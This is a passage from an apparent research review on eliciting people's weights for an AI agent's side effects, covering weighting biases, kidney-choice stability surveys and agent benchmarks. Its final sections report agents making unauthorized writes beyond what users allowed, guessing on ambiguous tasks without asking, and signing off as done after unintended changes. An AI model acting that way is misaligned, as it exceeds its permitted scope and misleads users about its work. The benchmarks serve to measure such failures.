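Dividing an attribute into parts should divide its weight among the parts and leave the total unchanged. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people three objectives and varied the number of attributes describing them from three to six. People gave more total weight to objectives that were described in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several methods, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

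Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) propose a different mechanism in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. In their model, people start with equal weights on all the attributes and then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. Suppose the greenhouse user's real weights are 0.5 for lamps, 0.2 each for water and delay, and 0.1 for the pail, and the user moves only 60% of the way from equal weights to these.

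| | Real weights | Lamps as one attribute | One attribute per lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight per attribute | – | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Total weight for lamps | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Loss in run A | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Loss in run B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The user considers run A worse, but run B scores worse if the form lists lamps as a single item. Listing each lamp separately happens to restore the right order. If this bias is stable, an analyst could estimate its size and correct the weights, which is the purpose of Jacobi and Hobbs's model.

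Whether individuals share a stable bias is less certain. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, criticize the earlier experiments for drawing conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. When people disagree, averages tend towards equal weights and may match nobody's actual weights. For example, if half of a group gives lamps a weight of 0.8 and the other half gives them 0.2, the average is 0.5.

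Pöyhönen's doctoral thesis, *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), shows that averages can hide how consistently individuals assign weights. One problem had two objectives, A with two parts and B with four. On average, people gave B a weight of 0.47 when they weighted the two objectives directly, but the weights they gave its four parts added up to 0.64. One person included in those averages gave B 0.77 and its parts a total of 0.79, which is almost perfectly consistent.

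This criticism limits the earlier finding but does not overturn it. If the same people answer both versions and each person is perfectly consistent, their average answers will not shift, because the average of their totals equals the total of their averages. Since the average did shift, some people must have changed their weights. The average does not show how many did, or whether others moved in the opposite direction.

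In a further experiment, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight (*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, 2001). They attribute this to answers that mainly reflect rank and to the rule that weights must add up to 1.

Both shifts can occur even if people rank perfectly when the rank order centroid formula is used to turn their rankings into weights. Suppose one user's real weights are 0.6 for lamps and 0.4 for delay. Lamps rank first of two, so the formula gives them 0.75. If an analyst then divides the lamps into two equal groups, each group has a real weight of 0.3 and ranks below delay, so the lamps' total falls to 0.39. If a second user's real weights are 0.8 for lamps and 0.2 for delay, both lamp groups rank above delay, and the same division raises their total from 0.75 to 0.89.

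A benchmark designer therefore cannot apply one correction to everybody. The designer can have each person weight both a short list and a detailed one, then ask about any large difference. Pöyhönen's thesis reports that people who learned more about the method showed less bias, but the groups were small and Pöyhönen calls the results very preliminary.

### Changing the starting point

When people estimate a number, they often stay too close to the first number they see or think of. Psychologists call this anchoring. Comparing SMART with swing weighting is a natural way to study anchoring in weights, because SMART starts from 10 and swing weighting from 100.

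Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, had 146 university students in Tehran weight cost, time, environmental effects and comfort for a choice among four kinds of public transport. Among the 108 whose most and least important attributes were the same under both methods, SMART gave the top attribute an average weight of 0.42 and the bottom one 0.07. Swing weighting gave them 0.36 and 0.13. (The paper's text swaps the two figures for the bottom attribute, but its table of differences gives them in this order.)

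Anchoring would produce this result. A person who anchors on 10 might score four attributes 10, 20, 35 and 70, so the top one counts seven times as much as the bottom one. If the same person anchors on 100, the scores might be 50, 70, 80 and 100, so the top one counts only twice as much.

Rezaei and colleagues propose the best-worst method as a remedy. On a scale from 1 to 9, people compare the most important attribute with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. A program then finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers. The method is meant to make errors from the two opposite anchors partly cancel. Among the 84 students whose top and bottom attributes were the same under all three methods, the top attribute got a weight of 0.56 under the best-worst method, compared with 0.43 under SMART and 0.37 under swing weighting.

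The researchers conclude that the best-worst weights are probably less biased. They argue that anchoring makes weights too equal under both SMART and swing weighting, so more widely spread weights should be closer to the truth. In support, they cite an earlier experiment by Rezaei in which people estimated quantities from graphics and he could check their answers. Both methods gave too little weight to the largest quantities and too much to the smallest.

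But nobody knows the students' true weights for buses and taxis, and a method can exaggerate differences. The best-worst method uses a 1-to-9 scale, as the standard analytic hierarchy process does. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, that scale produced much larger ratios than the balanced scale when both used the same words. The scale could therefore have produced the wider spread even if the method did not reduce anchoring.

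Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, looked for anchoring in trade-off matching. The 336 participants, from six European countries, considered apartments that differed in rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. The researchers calculated weights once from comparisons with each person's most important attribute and once from comparisons with the least important.

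| | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the most important | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Compared with the least important | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Both combined | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

One participant's answers show where the difference comes from. They implied that rent had 2.4 times the weight of commuting and that commuting had twice the weight of distance to the shops. Rent should then have had 4.8 times the weight of distance to the shops, but comparing the two directly gave 4. Any two of the three answers are enough to calculate all the weights, so the result depends on which two the analyst uses.

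The differences were small on average but not for every participant, and the largest change in one person's middle weight was 0.66. Sun and colleagues also used each participant's weights to rank simulated sets of five apartments. The rankings from the two kinds of comparison had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 means complete agreement.

They attribute the pattern to people starting from an attribute's worst level and not moving far enough away from it. Reluctance to give extreme answers would produce the same pattern, because comparing the most and least important attributes requires the largest ratio. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that the answers conflict than it does about the cause.

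It also provides little support for the remedy. The researchers calculated the combined method's weights from the same three answers, without asking participants a separate set of questions. With three attributes, the combined weight for the least important attribute must equal the one in the second row. For the other attributes, a procedure designed to compromise between conflicting answers gave weights in between. This makes the result less dependent on the choice of reference attribute, but does not show that it is closer to what people want. Asking the extra questions is still worthwhile, because the interviewer can discuss any conflicting answers with the user.

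### Are there true weights to recover?

Describing weights as biased suggests that people have weights in mind that the methods distort. Beattie and Baron defended a version of this view in 1991. According to Monat, they asked people to assess weights in six experiments and found no sensitivity to the range in five. They concluded that people have a "true weight" for each attribute that does not depend on the context. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's results allow a similar interpretation, since people who say that price matters most may be thinking of a plausible range of prices from experience, whatever prices the experimenter shows them. They could then be giving steady, sensible answers to a different question from the one the score requires.

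If that were the full explanation, weights based on people's own intuitive ranges should work especially well. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested such weights and found them no better than weights people gave for other ranges. Monat replies that the "intuitive" ranges in that study were still local, because the researchers did not ask people for the best and worst levels they could imagine.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. On this view, a person has general concerns and memories, and the question determines which of them affect the answer. Different questions can therefore produce different answers, and neither answer need be a distortion of a weight the person already had.

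The prominence effect, which Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described in 1988, is well-known evidence for this view. People give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In the greenhouse, a user might say that one broken lamp is exactly as bad as 12.5 litres of water on the floor, but reliably choose the water when forced to pick between them. These answers are inconsistent, and they don't show which one reflects the user's real weight for lamps.

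The experiments do not settle the dispute, partly because they use different standards. A range experiment needs no true weight, because if someone's trade-offs stay the same, their weights must change when the range does. A splitting experiment doesn't need one either, because it compares the total weight with the sum of its parts. Both can show that a set of answers is incoherent under either view. Claiming that a method gives an attribute too much weight does require a true weight for comparison, which no one has for preferences.

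A third possibility, between these two, is that people have a fairly definite order of concerns, and even know that one matters far more than another, without having exact ratios. That would explain why Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants usually got the same best job from all five methods while their ratios changed with the scale. It also fits the evidence on direct ratings, swing weights and SMART better than the idea that people have a precise weight such as 0.42 in mind. But the order is not completely stable either, since Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that dividing the attributes differently could change their rank.

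If people already have weights and the method distorts them in a known way, an analyst can correct conflicting answers without consulting the person again. If people construct their weights as they answer, there are no existing weights for a statistical correction to recover, so it makes more sense to show the person the conflict and let them decide which answer they stand by. Sun and colleagues see the constructed view as a reason for optimism, because a well-designed procedure could then help people form better-considered preferences. Such a procedure also has more influence over the result, so a published score should state which questions produced its weights.

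### From apartments to agents

No experiment on ranges, methods, splitting or anchoring appears to have used the side effects of AI agents. The closest studies measured whether people would tolerate a household robot's mess or which cancer-screening program they preferred, but did not test whether the weights people give an agent's side effects depend on how the question is asked.

Most of the weighting experiments ask people to choose something for the future, such as an apartment or a job. A person scoring an agent judges something that has already happened and that differed from what they expected. Surprise, blame and annoyance could all affect the weights they give. Someone might give a broken lamp more weight because the robot was not supposed to touch it, even if they would accept the same damage in exchange for a cheaper robot. The experiments do not show whether such reactions would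 make weights more or less stable.

Familiarity with an attribute could also affect how much its range influences the weight people give it. In Beattie and Baron's sixth experiment, the attributes were artificial scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that people could not relate to past experience, and the weights did respond substantially to the range. Many people know what a reasonable rent is, but few know how many altered database records would be a lot, so people weighting that attribute may rely heavily on the range that the benchmark's designer shows them. This would bring their weights closer to what theory requires but would also make a poorly chosen range more influential.

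The tendency to use round numbers seems more likely to carry over, since it appeared whichever attributes people chose for themselves. Splitting is a particular risk for agent scores because software logs record some kinds of change in much more detail than others. A list might have ten items for files and one for money simply because the log records files in more detail.

Many participants were students with no stake in the result, and Pöyhönen warns that laboratory results do not carry over directly to decisions made with an analyst's help. There are exceptions. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (2008), Hämäläinen and Alaja studied splitting in a real case about regulating a lake and river, with local residents as well as students. But Pöyhönen also points out that the experiments closely resemble surveys in which people fill in weights without further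 discussion. A benchmark designer who sends a form to a few hundred online workers would work under much the same conditions.

A fairly simple direct test would have two groups read about the same greenhouse, one with a lamp range of 0–4 and the other with a range of 0–2, and give swing weights. Both groups would then judge which run was worse in each of the same pairs of finished runs. If the groups agreed about the runs but their weights predicted different verdicts, the problem would be in how the weights were elicited. If their verdicts also differed, the range would have changed how people judged the damage itself, and rescaling the weights would not be enough to fix the score.

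## Surveys of whether weights persist and are shared

Unlike the weighting experiments, repeated surveys use the same question on different days. In two of the most detailed, participants choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differ on several features, and researchers fit weights to the choices rather than asking participants to state them. An analyst could similarly fit weights to a user's verdicts on pairs of greenhouse runs.

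### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The study had ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognize. The researchers ran the experiment twice. The larger version described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity, and it showed each repeated pair twice per session. The analysis covers only people who answered at least half of the questions, who were 52 of the 82 recruits in the larger version and 19 of the 30 in the smaller one.

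Stability means the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match that person's more common answer. In the larger version, it was above 98% for the three pairs designed to be easy and between 86% and 88% for the three designed to be hard. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average. Given the average and spread for the hard pairs, two answers picked at random from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time, which is more often than the stability figures suggest.

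On each hard pair, some participants never changed their answer, and a few split their own answers almost evenly. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. Stability barely changed when the researchers left out answers given in under three, six or nine seconds. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, for example, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the changes well either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five features.

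Close calls explained more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and used them to give both patients in a pair a total score. On the hard pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two totals were closer (the rank correlation between gap and stability was 0.54). The estimates drew on the repeated pairs, which could have produced part of this link, but a later study that left those pairs out also found it.

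The most informative questions for eliciting weights are near the point of indifference, such as whether a broken lamp is worse than 12 litres of water, but people answer these least reliably. A user will presumably always say that a fire is worse than a misplaced pail, but that answer hardly narrows down the weights.

### Response instability and model instability

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), the larger follow-up, had more than 1,400 participants and analyzed 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Patients now had eight features, and people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. Answers were less stable when more features conflicted, and among people whose choices seemed to depend on many features.

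Repeated pairs reveal only response instability. To find out whether the rule behind a person's answers had changed, Keswani and colleagues also measured what they call model instability:

1. They fitted a statistical model to the 60 choices a person made in one session, and another to the same person's choices in a different session.
2. They had both models predict the choice for 10,000 random pairs of patients.
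3. They corrected the share of matching predictions for chance, using (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). Two models that agree on 80% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%, score 0.6.

Either kind of instability can occur without the other. A greenhouse user with fixed weights might give different answers when asked twice to compare two runs that are almost equally bad. Another user might halve the weight on lamps and still answer every repeated question as before, because none of those questions was close enough for the change to alter the answer.

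The researchers divided participants at the median on each measure.

| | More stable answers | Less stable answers |
|---|---|---|
| More stable model | 147 people | 55 people |
| Less stable model | 49 people | 153 people |

The cut-off is the median, so the table shows how stable participants were relative to one another, not how many were stable in absolute terms. Both groups with more stable answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. The 55 people in the table's top-right cell kept using many features throughout. The 153 who were less stable on both measures changed how much importance they gave to features the most from one session to the next.

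A fitted model can change when the person's rule has not, because 60 choices are too few to determine the rule. Boerstler and colleagues had tested this by simulating respondents who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to separate sessions of these respondents agreed on 88.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 79.6% for real participants. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore have appeared even with perfect consistency, and a few careless answers would add to it. In the follow-up, models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12). This is better evidence of real change, because a constant amount of carelessness would not cause such a trend.

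Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each participant's choices, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were less stable on both measures than for those who were more stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was only 5 points, but that model did worse than the individual networks for every group. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, even a model with exactly the right weights will be wrong that often.

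In a further test, researchers trained a model on one session and tried it on later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training, and the increase was clear for three of the four training sessions. This suggests that weights can go out of date within two weeks, although the same increase would appear if people grew tired and answered more carelessly.

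### Repeating the question after weeks, months and years

In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) had 220 people in Germany use swing weighting on nine aspects of health and wellbeing, such as mobility, loneliness and pain, and repeat the exercise two weeks later. Only 42% put the same aspect first both times. Because the other aspects are rated against the first, changing it also changes the standard for every other rating.

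Moolla and colleagues compared the weights using the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. It was below 0.40 for five of the nine aspects and moderate for the other four. Patients with diabetes or rheumatic disease were less consistent than the general public, so familiarity with illness did not guarantee stable weights, though the patients were also older. Still, the average loss of value assigned to each health problem was similar in both rounds.

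Weights were steadier in two panels that tested a framework for judging medical treatments, perhaps because they used a coarse scale. In *Combining multicriteria decision analysis, ethics and health technology assessment*, half of 120 weights on a five-point scale stayed the same when panel members repeated the exercise, and another 39% moved by one point. The weights were less reliable than the scores that members gave the treatment on each criterion. A similar test in *Bridging health technology assessment (HTA) with multicriteria decision analyses (MCDA)* found no such difference between weights and scores.

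In *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016) asked Swiss residents to choose one of two policies for removing chemical traces from rivers and lakes, or neither, and repeated the questions after 6 and 24 months.

| Time between the two answers | Same choice |
|---|---|
| Within one session | 80% |
| 6 months | 63% |
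| 24 months | 59% |

Random picking would have produced matches roughly 40% of the time, given how often people chose each option. If carelessness were the only cause of mismatches, the match rate should still have been 80% after six months, unless memory of earlier answers had raised the rate within a session. Most of the later decline came in the first six months. People who had said they were certain of a choice were more likely to repeat it, so asking users how sure they are is an easy way to find the weights most likely to shift.

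The group's preferences changed less than individual choices did. Brouwer and colleagues mostly could not reject the hypothesis that the weights fitted to the whole sample had stayed the same, but the amounts people were willing to pay, calculated from their choices, differed significantly. Stable group weights are not the rule either, since *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* reports that surveys repeated once generally find significant differences in the structure of preferences.

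Weights can change without changing the decision. Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, found that weights for a Swiss wastewater decision shifted over time, though less with swing weighting than with a variant that combined it with SMART. One decentralized system still came first or second in 92% of the elicitations. Kuller, Beutler and Lienert (2023), in *Preference change in stakeholder group-decision processes in the public sector*, followed three public decisions through workshops held several months apart. Stakeholders often changed how they ranked the objectives, and these changes did not steadily shrink with practice. The best and worst options still stayed the same. Both results depend on the options being further apart than runs A and B are.

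### Causes of a changed answer

When a user's weight for lamps drops from 0.5 to 0.3, how the scorer should handle the two numbers depends on why the user's answer changed.

| Cause | Typical pattern in repeated answers | What the scorer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers conflict about as often after ten minutes as after two weeks | Average several answers |
| Real change of mind | Answers agree within a session but differ between sessions, and the new answer lasts | Use recent answers |
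| Unformed view | Answers shift with wording or order, then settle once the person has thought about examples | Allow time to deliberate, then ask again |
| Changed reading of the question | Answers change along with the person's account of what the question means | Improve the wording |

Averaging 0.5 and 0.3 is sensible if both are noisy measurements of the same opinion. But if the user has since learned that the lamps are cheap to replace, averaging leaves the score halfway between an outdated view and a current one.

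Keswani and colleagues point out that participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, in which case their early answers deserve more trust, or may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers do. They conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

Asking each question once in a single session cannot distinguish the four causes, because all of them can produce the same answer. Asking twice in one session gives a rough estimate of random error but cannot detect a change of mind that takes a week. A better design for the greenhouse would have users judge the same pairs of runs twice in one sitting, then again after a week and after a month, with some of the repeats reworded. Some users would explain in their own words what they took "out of place" to mean. At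 the end, each user would see their conflicting answers and say which one they stood by. The larger 2024 experiment and its follow-up repeated pairs within and between sessions, but their main stability figures combine the two kinds of repeat.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply similar distinctions to the human ratings that developers use to train language models. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to mistakes and one to a real but unsettled view. They inferred these causes largely from the content of each exchange, without asking the raters. A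 rater might instead have judged a greeting by its warmth one day and by its usefulness the next.

Repetition also fails to detect a consistent misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so looks perfectly reliable. In the greenhouse, a user might always take "delay" to mean time spent waiting, while the benchmark's designer meant the time at which the robot finished. Only asking the user what the word meant to them would reveal the mismatch.

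Discarding inconsistent people is also risky. In a second dataset, about how harmful various requests to an AI were, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may have favored harsh raters as well as careful ones.

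### Disagreement between people

If 50 users each give one weight for lamps, the spread of their answers combines disagreement between people with instability within each person. When the two are independent,

observed variance = variance between people + variance within a person.

Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.15 across users, and one user's answers have a standard deviation of 0.10 when the question is repeated. The variance between users is then 0.0225 − 0.0100 = 0.0125, so their lasting differences have a standard deviation of about 0.11. The intraclass correlation is 0.0125/0.0225, or 0.56. A designer who asked each user only once would overestimate the lasting differences, because the 0.15 includes variation in each user's own answers.

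In the kidney data, people disagreed with one another and were sometimes inconsistent themselves. On one hard pair, 53% of all answers favored patient A and 47% favored patient B. Most of this split came from disagreement between people, since on average each person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This comparison understates the difference because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had less estimation error than the single-session models.

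Thesis supervisors are closer to the position of someone scoring an agent, since they judge finished work on several criteria. Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, asked 84 supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each of five parts of a thesis, 35 criteria in all. Their average answers differed from the default weights in RubiSCoT, an AI system that grades theses, by an average of 4.3 percentage points per criterion. The largest gap was 16 points, for how well an introduction places the thesis within its academic field, which the system's designers had weighted more heavily than supervisors did.

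The average supervisor therefore disagreed with the system's designers. Gursahaney and colleagues do not report how much supervisors disagreed with one another, although they have released the individual answers. Each supervisor answered only once, so those answers cannot be used to distinguish lasting disagreement between supervisors from changes in each supervisor's own answers over time.

Supervisors can agree on a thesis's score even if they weight the criteria differently, because a thesis that is equally good on every criterion gets the same score under any weights. For 70 theses with two supervisors, the supervisors' scores for each part differed by only 4.4% on average. The AI system's scores differed from the supervisors' by 11.2% with its default weights and by 10.9% with the best-performing set of survey weights, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The survey was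 anonymous and included people from outside the university whose theses the system graded, so nobody can check whether supervisors who gave similar scores also used similar weights.

### Averages and the choice of whom to represent

Averaging people's conflicting weights can give the opposite verdict from the one most of them would reach. Suppose two of every five greenhouse users care mainly about lamps, while the other three care as much about water and delay as about lamps.

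| | Lamps | Water | Delay | Pail | Loss in run A | Loss in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two users in five | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Three users in five | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Average of all five | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Averaging the weights scores run A as slightly worse, although three of the five users consider run B worse. It also scores the runs as nearly equal, which none of the five believes. The minority determines the result because its weights are more lopsided. Averaging also assumes that each user's weights, which total 1, represent the same amount of concern, even if one user would be distraught at any damage and another would hardly mind.

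Averaging people's answers deals with random error much better than with disagreement. Moolla and colleagues' group values stayed similar even though individuals changed their answers, because many of the changes cancelled out. But a stable average is no evidence that its weights suit any particular user. Boerstler and colleagues warn that pooling answers may be inappropriate for a tool meant to follow one person's values, and that it can dilute minority opinions.

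A score for one person's robot should start from that person's expectation, because a panel's opinion cannot replace what that person expected. It is less clear that the user alone should set the weights. Boerstler and colleagues observe that someone choosing between two patients may be indifferent to a choice that matters to the patients. Likewise, a user who never enters the greenhouse may not mind a wet floor on which a gardener could slip. It seems reasonable to let the user's expectation determine what counts as a difference, and to give the people who bear the consequences a say in how much it counts. A benchmark for many users could publish separate results for groups with clearly different weights, so that buyers can see which group's priorities resemble their own.

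### Kidney patients and greenhouse lamps

In both kidney choices and judgments of an agent's errors, a person compares two cases that differ on several features, and a weighted sum may describe the result. Judgments of an agent's errors are therefore also likely to be less stable when the call is close, especially since Brouwer and colleagues' respondents were also more consistent, at least over six months, when the policies differed more.

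The rates themselves are much less likely to carry over. The participants in the kidney surveys were members of the public with no stake in the outcome, and Boerstler and colleagues expect that doctors or patients might answer differently. A greenhouse user owns the lamps and knows what a replacement costs, which could make the answers steadier. But the user may also be annoyed on the day of the accident and forgiving a week later, and nobody in the surveys had just lost anything.

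The kidney surveys also have no expected state, because participants chose between two patients without having asked for anything. The surveys therefore cannot show whether people remember their expectations accurately. A user who has seen the robot use a hose may come to believe that they always knew it might. If so, they would score the same run differently a month later, even if their weights stayed the same, because the expected state had changed. A survey for agents should record what the user expects before the run and ask about it again afterwards.

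## How agent benchmarks score final states

Designers of agent benchmarks rarely ask users what they expected or how much a difference matters to them. They usually write down an acceptable outcome themselves and check each run against it. Their rules still contain weights, because by deciding what to check and what counts as a failure, they also decide how much each difference matters.

### Exact comparison with a reference state

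*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 tasks from retail, hotel booking, car insurance and two company help desks. A typical task is to refund part of an order or change a reservation. The agent talks to a simulated user, reads the company's policy and changes records through software tools. When the agent stops, a program compares the final database with a reference database containing the intended result. It does this by comparing their hashes, which are short codes that change if the contents change. If the hashes differ, the run fails and the program lists the fields that don't match.

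In 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message must also meet a requirement, such as not disclosing confidential information about a hotel. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product, so a run must pass every check.

This demanding standard catches many failures. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs and found an unintended extra change in 43% of them. In 67% of the failed runs, the agent had changed some data, received no error from its last tool call and signed off as if it had finished. A grader that checked only for those signs would have passed these runs.

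The 40 tasks in *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) run on a real computer with a calendar, email, reminders and notes. The agent succeeds if it reaches any state in a set of acceptable final states, which suits requests that several outcomes would satisfy. Thinkingbox leaves out such requests because each of its tasks has a single reference state. STAGE-Claw also awards points out of 100, so a partly successful run gets partial credit.

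### Weights implied by a pass-or-fail check

Let d_i be 1 if feature i differs from the reference state and 0 if it matches, and let C be the set of features that the benchmark checks. The verdict of an exact comparison is then

V = Π_{i∈C} (1 − d_i).

A single mismatch makes V zero, however well the rest of the run went. A weighted sum with a pass mark would give the same verdicts if each checked feature had enough weight to fail the run by itself and every other feature had a weight of 0. In effect, any checked mismatch has infinite weight and any unchecked one has none. (In terms of goal state divergence, a run passes only if the set of differences contains no checked fluent.)

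If a benchmark checks all four attributes in the greenhouse, runs A and B both fail, and the score can't show which was worse. If it checks only that the robot watered the plants and put the pail back, run A passes despite two broken lamps, and run B fails.

Averaging many runs doesn't remove the problem. If one robot breaks two lamps in one run out of ten, another leaves the pail out of place in two runs out of ten, and neither makes any other mistakes, their pass rates are 90% and 80%. With the weights used earlier, 10 for each lamp and 1 for the pail, their average losses are 2 and 0.2, so the robot with the higher pass rate has ten times the average loss.

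Thinkingbox has the same property. A retail run fails whether the agent refunds the wrong item or gives a support ticket the wrong status. But the agent's final message doesn't count toward the score in 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent could make the right change, tell the user something false about it and still pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and accept it because grading every message would require a language model, whose judgments can vary.

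STAGE-Claw shows how the way a program records a state can leave some features unchecked. The system takes snapshots to confirm that it can rebuild each test environment identically. These include reminder names, note titles and the next 30 days of the calendar. Comparing snapshots from before and after a run would not reveal that an agent had rewritten the body of a note or deleted an appointment six weeks away. The checks written for a particular task may cover more, but only what their author thought to include.

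### Permission as an alternative to importance

A benchmark can also ask whether the user allowed a change instead of how much it matters. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, from October 2026, does this with SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has an authorization set A, which lists the writes (actions that change data) that the user's request permits. If W is the set of writes the agent carried out, the collateral damage is

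CD = W \ A,

meaning every write in W that is not in A. The only automatic exception lets the agent mark a message as read while dealing with it. A program with no language model in it makes this comparison and separately checks whether the agent achieved the goal.

In one SABench task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent emailed complaint about a software fault. The authorization set contains one write, a reply to that email. Four of the 11 models tested also added a comment to a linked internal ticket. SABench reports that those runs met the goal but caused collateral damage.

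SABench evaluates actions, so it can penalize a run whose final state is exactly what the user expected. An agent that archives the wrong email and then moves it back has still made an unauthorized write. Some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails fit the description. In these tasks the authorization set is empty, and the agent should ask before doing anything. If it guesses and forwards the email the user had in mind, that still counts as damage.

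The agent does not see the authorization set. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which studies agents that exceed their instructions on ordinary programming tasks, explains that if the prompt states the permitted scope, the agent only has to match its actions to the text. In normal use, it must work out the limits from context.

Each of the 11 models attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorized write in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized write, mostly on the ambiguous tasks.

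| | Runs | Met the goal | Met the goal but made an unauthorized write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous tasks | 495 | 495 | 192 (38.8%) |
| Other tasks | 1,716 | 1,477 | 60 (4.1%) |
| All tasks | 2,211 | 1,972 | 252 (12.8%) |

The ambiguous tasks have no goal condition, so every run on them counts as meeting the goal. The better estimate of how often a success score hides unauthorized writes is the 4.1% for clear requests (95% interval, 2.2% to 6.4%). Another 85 runs on clear requests made unauthorized writes and also failed the goal, so an ordinary success score would have marked them as failures.

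The 38.8% is still a poor result, since every model had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous. But it measures a failure to ask, not unwanted changes left behind after a clear request.

Models with similar completion rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorized writes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorized writes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% and made unauthorized writes in 7.5%. Newer models have superseded all 11 models, so these rates are an outdated guide to current agents. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 32% of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5, passed 67%. Newer models do not always do better, however. GPT-6 Astra passed 58% of runs, compared with 65% for the older GPT-5.4.

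### Visibility and looser rules

SABench gives a separate label to damage that people outside the workspace can see, such as an email to the wrong customer. Half of the runs with collateral damage (169 of 337) had this label. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states that the label shows only who could observe a write, and that collateral damage measures noncompliance, not harm. The label therefore does not grade severity, since an unnecessary thank-you note to a client counts as external while canceling a whole series of staff meetings counts as internal.

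The researchers also recalculated the results under three looser rules. The last column shows how closely each rule's ranking of the models matches the default ranking, where 1 means complete agreement.

| Rule | What it forgives | Runs with damage | Agreement with default ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Marking a handled message as read | 15.2% | – |
| Bookkeeping | Marking any message as read, and comments or status updates on tickets the agent may already edit | 15.2% | 1.00 |
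| Same item | Any extra change to an item the agent may already edit | 13.3% | 0.96 |
| External only | Everything that stays inside the workspace | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Each looser rule sets the weight of some violations to zero. The bookkeeping rule removes only 12 of the 421 unauthorized writes. Counting only external damage halves the overall rate and changes how some models rank. GLM-5 goes from the third-lowest damage rate under the default rule to the seventh-lowest, while GPT-5.4-mini goes from seventh-lowest to fourth-lowest.

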